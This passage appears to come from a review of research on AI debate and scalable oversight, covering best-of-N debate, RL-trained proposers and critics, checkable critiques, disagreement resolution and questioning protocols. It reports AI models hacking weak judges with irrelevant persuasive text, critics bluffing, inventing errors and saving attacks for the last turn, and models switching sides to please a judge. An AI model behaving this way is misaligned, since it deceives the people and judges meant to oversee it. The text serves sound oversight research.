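Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refuting the opponent made the judge more accurate. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, and 68% after reading a single consultant. The judge was as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater could reply, as after two-round ones. Most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from seeing evidence for both answers, which matters most when the judge can't read the source.

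### Choosing the best of many samples

Researchers in 2026 turned to problems that the judge can see in full. Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheap stand-in for training in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*. Their procedure, nested best-of-N, works as follows for each problem:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each.
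2. A weaker judge reads every solution with each of its critiques and gives a probability that the solution is right.
3. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers favor the critiques that lower this probability most. The average probability under that choice becomes the solution's score.
4. To imitate a trained proposer, they favor the solutions with the highest scores.
5. They then calculate how often the chosen solution is actually right, which is the proposer's accuracy.

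"Favor" has an exact meaning here. Best-of-n draws n candidates at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. If there are N candidates and one of them ranks r-th from the bottom, its chance of selection is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 candidates and n = 10, the top candidate is selected 18% of the time and one of the top ten is selected 89% of the time. The researchers can calculate this for different values of n without writing new solutions. They can also strengthen only one player at a time to see whose strength affects the result.

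An invented example with two solutions and two critiques of each shows what a critic can add:

| Judge's probability that the solution is right | Wrong solution | Right solution |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 90% | 80% |
| First critique | 70% | 70% |
| Second critique | 20% | 60% |
| Average of the two critiques | 45% | 65% |
| More damaging critique | 20% | 60% |

A proposer that only has to please the judge will offer the wrong solution. With a critic, the right solution scores higher, whether the critic picks a critique at random or always uses the more damaging one. Making the critic stronger therefore has no benefit in this example.

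The real results followed a similar pattern. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, without hidden reasoning, and the 28 problems covered programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval led the judge to accept more of them, but fewer were correct, which machine-learning researchers call over-fitting to the judge. On the puzzles, the same selection made the proposer about 20 points more accurate, so even a weak judge can be useful.

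Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the proofs. A rebuttal from the proposer helped further on programming and puzzles but made the proposer less accurate on proofs. Because debates use more computation than a single answer, the researchers also tried giving the proposer a larger thinking budget instead. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on proofs.

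Making the critic stronger had no clear effect on the proposer's accuracy. Training a critic may still be useful, because the experiment couldn't detect small gains, and its estimates became noisier as selection concentrated on a few critiques. The effect varied between problems. Selecting stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the best critiques included an input on which the program fails. On another problem, the critic couldn't find such an input, and selecting more damaging critiques made the proposer less accurate.

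A follow-up to the Arcadia Alignment results measured two uses of extra critiques separately. Averaging the judge's reactions to several ordinary critiques helped a lot, because it made the score depend less on luck. Picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

Best-of-N also treats each problem separately, whereas a model in training can carry a trick from one problem to the next. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this in 2026 when they trained on only a fifth of their problems. The model's skill at pleasing the judge transferred to new problems better than the mathematical skill of a model trained on the true answers. They suggest that a model may be able to exploit one weakness in a judge on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific to each. Training on even a few problems where a model can fool the judge may therefore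 teach it to fool the judge on many others.

### When the critic wins too often

Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and a weaker model judged whether to accept it. For comparison, they also trained one proposer with only the judge and another on the true answers.

Debate made the proposer more accurate on new problems. With the weak judge, its final accuracy was between those of the other two proposers. But the judge became less reliable because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn solutions in strong language whether or not it had found a mistake. A judge as capable as the debaters also rejected more correct solutions over time, though the increase was slower and smaller.

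The proposer can still improve as long as right solutions get a higher average reward than wrong ones. If the critic improves until the judge rejects everything, every solution gets zero reward and the proposer can't learn. The gain in accuracy therefore depends on the judge still being able, at least somewhat, to tell good solutions from bad ones. The published curves come from a single run of each arrangement, so they show what can happen, not how often.

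In one version the critic spoke twice and the proposer could reply only in between. The critic learned to hold back its attack until the last turn, when nobody could answer it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) calls this a last-mover advantage and compares the format with American policy debate, a contest with stricter rules about the order of speeches. A comment on the post proposes two remedies:

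- The final speech could contain no new arguments, except in reply to something the other side has only just said. The judge would have to enforce this.
- Either debater could give up a little of its reward to buy another round. If the critic saved a bad argument for the end, the proposer could pay to expose it.

The second remedy goes back to Barnes and Christiano's 2020 work. It would discourage late attacks that are easy to refute, but an honest proposer would still lose some reward for each reply. A critic that could write endless bad objections without penalty might keep reducing its opponent's reward, unless the rules penalized the loser of the extra round instead.

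### A judge that stayed reliable

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a more encouraging result. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which on its own solved 66.7% of the validation problems, a set kept out of training to measure progress. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

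In the main version, Alice wrote a solution and Bob wrote one critique. In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. The true answers played no part in either kind of training, but the researchers used them to measure how well the judge's votes matched the truth. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) / √(all accepted × all rejected × all right × all wrong)

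It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Like macro-F1, it can show that a judge has begun to accept or reject nearly everything, even if the judge's accuracy hardly changes.

In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily while Alice's reward kept rising. Her accuracy reached a peak and then declined. With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy rose to a higher peak and then held roughly steady. The peaks on the validation problems were:

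| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy of the proposer |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers approximates the best that a judge could achieve. In unrounded figures, it scored 77.30, which is 4.67 points above the baseline of 72.63. Debate scored 74.74, which is 2.11 points above the baseline, so it recovered about 45% of the 4.67-point gap.

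The 45% is a rough estimate because it divides one small difference by another. Only one run used true answers, compared with three for the baseline and four for debate. If that run's real peak were 75.9%, the low end of its margin of error, the same calculation would give about 65%. The researchers also treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge overstates their statistical confidence.

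A gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy lasted as training continued. Comparing peaks assumes that developers can stop training at the peak, but they would need the true answers to find it. Without those answers, they would see only the rising reward and might train well past the peak. A baseline model could then lose much of what it had learned, while a model trained by debate would lose little.

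In the baseline, where Alice had no opponent, she learned to add text that influenced the verdict but had nothing to do with the mathematics. One such habit appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob as her opponent, Alice didn't develop the same habits, although she still skipped steps and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed.

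Kenton and colleagues also tried simpler remedies, but these weren't enough. Giving the judge a second solution for comparison and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking than the baseline. Having Alice write short numbered steps, to make her solutions clearer, led to a lower peak and a quick decline.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, but training rewarded right answers more, and she reached about the same peak as before. This suggests that the reward can overcome an explicit instruction to mislead. The researchers call the test mild because a model with a deeply learned habit of deception might be harder to change than one that has only been given an instruction.

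Debate also had drawbacks. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so she took longer to reach her peak. She also stopped improving before reaching the level of the model trained on true answers, and the researchers don't know why.

### Weaker judges and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This judge's MCC fell fastest in the baseline, more slowly with a critique, and most slowly when Alice could also answer the critique. With the rebuttal, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. The stronger judge gained nothing from a rebuttal because a critique alone had already kept it reliable.

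Bob's behaviour explains why the reply helped. Before the weakened judge, he often invented mistakes in the solution, and the judge usually accepted his claims. When Alice could respond, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, as Fluet and Lanzi's model of cross-examination would predict. But Alice's rebuttals also became more aggressive, and the researchers describe the result only as tentative support for longer debates.

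Kenton and colleagues care less about Bob's honesty than about Alice's because, as in the original proposal, developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a highly motivated lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the case is good. If Bob's attacks lead Alice to write correct solutions, his false claims don't harm the user. One result supports this view. When the researchers told both players to mislead and used the weakened judge, the judge made more mistakes, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate.

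But Bob's false claims do harm if they drown out the true ones. A judge who has learned nothing from 20 objections may miss the one that matters. The researchers concede that Bob's conduct doesn't inspire confidence.

### Why critiques need a word limit

Bob has an advantage because he reads Alice's solution before he writes. He can attack whatever looks weakest, while Alice has to prepare for every possible attack. In the early runs without a word limit, he used this advantage to overwhelm the judge, and Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. This outcome isn't inevitable, since Wells and colleagues' proposer kept improving despite a dishonest critic.

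The final version set a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. Bob's private thinking was still unlimited. The three limits gave similar peaks, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. The researchers think that a critic will learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict it.

A word limit is crude because it restricts good and bad objections equally. Bob can say "the solution divides by x − 2, which is zero when x = 2" in a dozen words. But a mistake that depends on how two distant parts of a proof fit together might take 300 words to explain, and a critic limited to 150 would have to leave something out. Short critiques may therefore work worst for the errors that judges most need help with. Kenton and colleagues hope that stronger judges or better rules will allow a looser limit.

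### Why the two mathematics experiments differ

Both experiments trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics before a weaker judge, and in both the proposer became more accurate. They disagree about whether the judge stays reliable. Their set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The debaters could already solve most of them | The debaters started slightly below 66% |
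| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens, or somewhat under 600 words | Much more room |
| Critique | No short limit | At most 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, or proposer in the longer version |
| Judge during training | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Stayed reliable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the models. When problems are easy, few solutions contain mistakes for an honest critic to find. If 90 out of 100 solutions are right, a critic who objects only to real mistakes can win at most 10 times, compared with 35 times if 65 are right. Any further win requires the judge to reject a correct solution. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that the easy problems led Wells and colleagues to restrict their model's private reasoning. A critic with less time to think will find it harder to find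 a real mistake, which makes bluffing relatively more attractive.

Training can also fail to teach the players much, as when Guan and Hou trained small models for prover-estimator debate. They attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way such models learn, not to size alone. The DeepMind debaters were more capable and did learn. Tests of earlier and later versions against each other showed Bob improving for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for the first 40%.

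Speaking last can't by itself explain the difference, because Bob also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment. But he spoke only once and briefly, so he couldn't pretend to agree and then attack when it was too late for his opponent to answer.

The experiments differed in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The word limit has the best evidence, because the critic took over in the DeepMind team's early runs without one. To test the other explanations, researchers could train the same pair of models on easy and hard problems, with the same limits and the same order of speeches.

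### Critics rewarded for conveying the truth

If a critic rewarded for winning learns to bluff, an alternative is to reward it for helping the judge reach the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with solutions from a fixed version of Alice, using the true answers to set Bob's reward. In one experiment, Bob only had to say whether each solution was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, whether that meant defending the solution or attacking it, and he improved only slowly.

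So Bob could recognise many of the mistakes but had trouble convincing the judge of them. The researchers suggest that the judge may have stuck too firmly to its first impression, or that its votes may have varied so much that Bob couldn't learn which arguments worked.

The reward for conveying the truth also requires known answers, and developers who have those answers can train the proposer on them directly. They could still train an honest critic on problems with known answers and then use it on other problems, but this experiment didn't test whether the critic would stay honest on those.

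### A critic whose claims someone can check

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic that doesn't argue. After a model writes a text or a program, the critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, and an outside checker tests whether the mistake is real. The critic earns 1 if it is and the writer earns 1 if it isn't, while the other gets 0. The critic can't win by exaggerating, because the checker examines only the claim. This resembles the ledger debate, in which Bob points to one entry and the judge looks it up.

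The method works on tasks that have no single correct answer. In one experiment, models wrote short biographies, and the checker compared the disputed fact with Wikipedia. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by the model Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Share of facts that are correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | – |
| Reward from a fixed scoring model | 72.3% | – |
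| Checking every fact | 86.7% | 439,000 |
| Checking the fact the critic names | 88.9% | 77,000 |

The critic therefore greatly reduced the resources needed for checking without making the biographies less accurate. However, the tool that checked facts during training also measured the final results, so any kind of error it missed would have affected both the training and the measurement. The test covered only 50 people.

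In the second experiment, the critic proposed a test that a program might fail. One model's average score on a set of programming benchmarks rose from 50.8% to 53.2%, and another's rose from 55.1% to 56.6%. Both did slightly better than models trained with a fixed collection of tests, although they trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the critic has to keep learning, a question on which the other studies disagree. The Arcadia Alignment team found no clear benefit from a stronger critic, while Kenton and colleagues report that frozen critics did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs. In *RLAC*, a critic that never changed helped at first and then stopped helping. In the programming experiment, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed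 above 39%. The frozen critic had begun to propose small variations on its earlier tests, and the writer had learned to avoid them.

A writer needs time to learn a critic's habits, so the problem would only show up in a longer run. That may be why best-of-N showed no benefit from a stronger critic. The difference in the final programs was small, though. On one benchmark, the model trained with the frozen critic scored 92.1% and the other model scored 93.3%, a gap of two problems out of 164.

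The frozen critic had a different effect on the biographies, where Wu and colleagues ran this comparison with a smaller model:

| Critic | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained alongside the writer | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With the frozen critic, a slightly higher share of the facts was correct, partly because the writer said less. With the trained critic, the biographies contained more correct facts than before and far fewer wrong ones. Which result is better depends on whether the reader prefers a longer biography with one more mistake.

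The checker was essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its findings with random ones, the biographies' accuracy fell slightly during training, to 60.7%. On a question such as whether a policy is wise, a critic can still pick out a claim to examine, but nobody has a tool that can check it.

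## Tests of less adversarial rules

A critic rewarded for winning may learn to bluff, and on many questions nobody can check its claims one by one. Researchers have therefore tried less adversarial rules, which let AI systems choose which answer to defend, change their position, or answer a judge's questions.

### Letting the AI choose its side

Consultancy looks weak partly because researchers usually force the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time. Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that open consultancy is a stronger and more informative baseline. In this version, developers would let the AI choose its answer and reward it for convincing the judge, even if they suspect it wants to mislead them. If right answers are easier to argue for, the AI will get more reward by choosing them.

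This could work better than debate when judges are erratic. Suppose a judge's confidence averages 60% after an argument for the right answer and 55% after one for the wrong answer, each with a standard deviation of 20 points. A judge comparing two such arguments in a debate would favor the right side only about 57% of the time. An AI that can't predict the judge's swings does best by always choosing the right answer. It can also work out the answer in front of the judge before committing to one. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do that, because half the time the result would hurt its case.

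The example assumes that an argument is equally convincing with or without an opposing one. A commenter on the post objected that an AI can write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and that a judge may need to see both to tell which is wrong. If the false proof is more convincing, an AI that chooses its own side will always pick it.

Another commenter, who had worked on the earlier experiments, defended random assignment as a way to measure what supervision adds, because it stops a judge from scoring well just by trusting a reliable consultant. They added that debate training would also reward the AI for choosing an answer it could defend, so open consultancy should be compared with a debate that allows the same choice. Roger agreed that debate has this benefit when used as a reward.

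### Debaters with views of their own

An AI that can choose its side won't necessarily argue for what it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. Each model then chose a side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favor, but rarely switched without a description.

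The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and didn't play the part described. Models persuaded it more often when they argued for their original views, both in debate and in consultancy. But when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model without knowing the model's views, it rated the ones against the model's view as clearer and more relevant.

Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's existing leanings could also explain it. On a given question, Haiku chose the same side in 78% to 86% of trials on average, whoever was arguing, so it probably leaned toward one side already. If it shared the debaters' position that, for example, an official shouldn't take a bribe, they would win more often when defending that position, whether or not they were sincere. A better test would use questions on which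 the debaters and the judge disagree. The questions also had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the truth had an advantage.

The same study compared two speaking orders. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings. The second speaker could answer the first in every round and had the last word. But the first speaker had chosen its side to suit the misleading description, and the second got the other side. The second speaker may have won partly because it often had the side Haiku preferred.

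In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues had both debaters speak at the same time, each seeing only the earlier rounds. This removes the advantage of speaking second, but neither side can answer the other's final speech.

### Letting debaters change their minds

A debater who chose its side may still discover halfway through that it is wrong. The rules that Michael and colleagues gave AI debaters allowed them to concede an objection, but they still had to defend their answer. In Disagreement Resolution, which Jiang and colleagues based on human mediation, the AIs can adopt each other's answers. It works as follows:

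1. Two AIs answer a question independently and explain their reasoning. If they disagree, the exchange begins.
2. Each reads the other's reasoning, lists every specific point of conflict and says who has the stronger argument on it.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they agree, up to five times.
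5. The judge confirms or overrules the shared answer, or chooses between the answers if the AIs still disagree.

The aim is to find the crux, a disputed premise, step or smaller question that the disagreement depends on. In one example, the AIs have to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and pick the intermediate result from a list. One picks 6 and offers 3 × 7 + 3 = 24. The other picks 3/7 and offers (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The crux is whether the first calculation uses all four numbers, and anyone can see that it leaves out a 7. A standard debate also led the judge to the right answer in this example.

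When one AI starts out right and the other wrong, each can keep its answer or switch. Jiang and colleagues name the four possible moves persistence (staying right), recovery (switching to the right answer), overthinking (switching to the wrong one) and stubbornness (staying wrong):

| AI that was right | AI that was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Recovery | Both are right |
| Overthinking | Stubbornness | Both are wrong, an "agreement trap" |
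| Persistence | Stubbornness | They still disagree |
| Overthinking | Recovery | They swap answers and still disagree |

The judge's accuracy is then approximately

(1 − a) × P(both end up right) + (1 − b) × q × P(they still disagree)

where a is the chance that the judge rejects a shared answer, b is the chance that it rejects both answers when the AIs disagree, and q is the chance that it otherwise picks the right one. Suppose that out of 100 exchanges, 60 end with both AIs right, 36 with both wrong and four in disagreement. A judge who accepts every agreement and guesses in the other four cases will be right 62 times. In a standard debate all 100 would end in disagreement, and the same judge would be right 50 times.

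Jiang and colleagues prove that their method does at least as well as debate when the judge is weak enough and the AIs' confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. The proof assumes that q falls to one half as the judge's own ability to answer questions falls to zero. This assumption excludes much of the benefit debate is supposed to offer, which is helping judges decide questions they couldn't answer alone. In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered about 24% of the questions from one science test without help and 64% to 69% after a debate. Guessing between the debaters' answers would have given 50%.

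### Results on expert-level questions

The experiment used 620 multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests. On each, exactly one of two AIs had initially given the right answer. In the debates, each AI had to keep defending its initial answer. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The comparison also included two consultants who argued separately and never saw each other's arguments. These are the average accuracies:

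| Pair of AIs | Stronger AI's own answer | Two separate consultants | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of AIs, judge and test, and 8 of those differences were statistically significant. But on average a judge would have done slightly better by always believing the stronger AI, and debate did worse than two separate consultants.

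Believing the stronger AI requires knowing which one it is. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a set of questions where each AI was right about half of the time. Averaging the 12 published results gives an accuracy of about 59% for Disagreement Resolution and 42% for debate. Always believing one AI would give about 50%, so the exchange in Disagreement Resolution helped the AIs find the right answer.

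The benefit was largest for the weakest judges. With the first pair of AIs, the weakest judges scored an average of 6.3 points higher than with debate, while the two stronger groups scored about three or four points lower. Strong judges can apparently learn something from watching two sides attack each other.

### When both AIs agree on a wrong answer

The AIs agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of their 607 shared answers. The judge therefore had almost no effect on the result, so a developer using this method would mostly be trusting the AIs.

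That trust can be misplaced. On the hardest test, Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the judges to the right answer only 38% of the time, worse than tossing a coin between their initial answers. GPT-4o adopted Claude's answer in 86% of its moves, so the result depended mainly on Claude, which did poorly on these questions. The AIs' stated confidence did little to reveal such failures. The published calibration scores imply that GLM-4.6 reported high confidence in more than 90% of the turns it ended on a wrong answer.

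Jiang and colleagues assume that the AIs generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest AI would threaten debate and their own method similarly. But oversight is needed largely because developers can't take honesty for granted. In a debate, a lying AI faces an opponent with an incentive to expose it, while in Disagreement Resolution its partner may adopt its answer, and the judge accepts nearly every agreement. The experiment didn't include any dishonest AIs, so it couldn't measure this difference.

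The test also did not involve training, where a reward for agreement could lead both AIs to tell the same lie, as Irving and colleagues warned. Its questions excluded every case where both AIs started with the same wrong answer. In those cases the AIs would have no disagreement to resolve, so no exchange would take place.

### Discussion without a judge

If the judge only approves what the AIs agree on, developers could drop the judge. Researchers also use the word "debate" for a method without a judge, in which several AIs answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this method from debate before a judge and cite Du and colleagues' 2023 work as an early example of it. Du and colleagues reported that discussion made models more accurate and better at reasoning.

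Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the gain came from the vote. They gave seven tests to groups of five copies of a small model, and compared three forms of discussion with a simple vote on the initial answers:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best result with discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

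Voting did better than discussion on average for both models, and longer discussions usually lowered accuracy. For Qwen, voting's advantage came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the best discussion method 76%. On the other six tests, the averages were almost equal.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each AI assigns a weight to every answer and adds one to an answer's weight whenever a member of the group gives it. Suppose an AI gives the right answer a weight of 6 and the wrong one a weight of 4, so it is right 60% of the time. If it hears five answers from similar AIs, on average three will be right and two wrong. Its weights then become 9 and 6, so it is still right 60% of the time. The share may rise or fall in a particular discussion, but its expected value stays the same, which makes it a martingale. Voting, by contrast, amplifies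 a small advantage when the AIs' errors are unrelated, as in the jury theorem.

The model leaves out the reasons for an answer. An AI that sees someone demonstrate the solution may be more likely to switch from wrong to right than the reverse, as people were in group discussions of the card problem. Later studies look for ways to create such an advantage:

- *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that discussion can raise expected accuracy if AIs state their confidence and are more confident when right. More varied initial answers can also help by raising the chance of success before the discussion begins.
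- *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training for discussion can make AIs better at criticising what they read, which pushes them towards the right answer.
- *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale model with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat a vote if the AIs learn about underlying concepts from each other's answers.

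### Questions from the judge

Letting the judge ask questions brings debate closer to inquisitorial procedure. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, asking questions did not make human judges more accurate. Elasky and colleagues also found no significant effect in preliminary runs with AI judges, and left judges' questions out of their main experiment.

Questioning may still be useful despite these results, because the debaters in both experiments had access to the same evidence. In the court experiment by Block and colleagues, a questioning judge had the advantage only when just one party knew the decisive fact. A fairer test of questioning would give one debater evidence that its opponent has not seen.

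A judge's questions matter more in consultancy, where no opponent can ask them. But in Michael and colleagues' study, human judges often failed to get the key evidence out of dishonest consultants, so being able to ask questions gives little protection by itself.

### Trusting one AI under questioning

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when questioning a single AI is enough to justify accepting its claim. They treat the questioning as an interactive proof, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Here the checker is a person who can make mistakes.

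Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, for example that Lee's keynote and panel must not overlap. In each round, she picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If a check fails, she rejects the claim. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each correctly performed check has at least a 1/J chance of finding it, whatever the AI says.

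Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that she performs it correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

r = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/r after each successful check. To limit the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%, she accepts only when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. The AI can't raise this risk by adapting its answers. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee depends on these conditions:

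- The claim is definitely true or false, and the AI can't change it during the questioning.
- Each check that counts as evidence has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim.
- The person performs each check correctly with a known minimum probability, even if the AI presents its answers confusingly.

For a true claim to succeed, the AI must also give usable answers, and the person must have time for enough checks. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail by mistake. The organiser can ask other questions to understand the schedule better, but they count as evidence only if she mixes them with random checks at a rate fixed in advance.

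The method needs neither an honest AI nor an opponent, but it can require many checks. With 100 requirements and an organiser who performs 90% of checks correctly, reaching the threshold takes more than 300 successful checks. She could instead check every requirement twice with 200 comparisons and, if her mistakes were unrelated, miss a given conflict only 1% of the time. As with long arguments, random checks save work only when a false claim would fail many of them.

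Some mathematical claims have this property. To check the product of two large matrices, a person can multiply both the original matrices and the claimed product by a random list of zeros and ones. A wrong product shows up at least half of the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with doing the whole multiplication by hand, for the same total effort:

| Method | Highest chance of accepting a wrong product | Lowest chance of accepting a right one |
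|---|---|---|
| Whole multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the random checks meet both targets, at most 5% and at least 90%. But the figures for human reliability are assumptions, and a slightly easier multiplication would also meet both targets.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one AI questioned another. The questioner chose its own challenges and didn't follow the evidence rule, so the guarantee doesn't apply. These are the shares of initial answers that it accepted without the other AI changing them:

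| AI answering | AI questioning | Test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 15% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 37% | 73% |

Haiku could tell right answers from wrong ones on the easier test but not on the harder one. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to every question on the easier test, Haiku accepted only 6% of the answers. When they also told Sonnet that the questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9%, but the difference could be due to chance. Haiku accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes more often than its deliberately wrong answers, probably because the honest mistakes came on questions that were hard for both models.

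The simulations involved no people, so they can't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.
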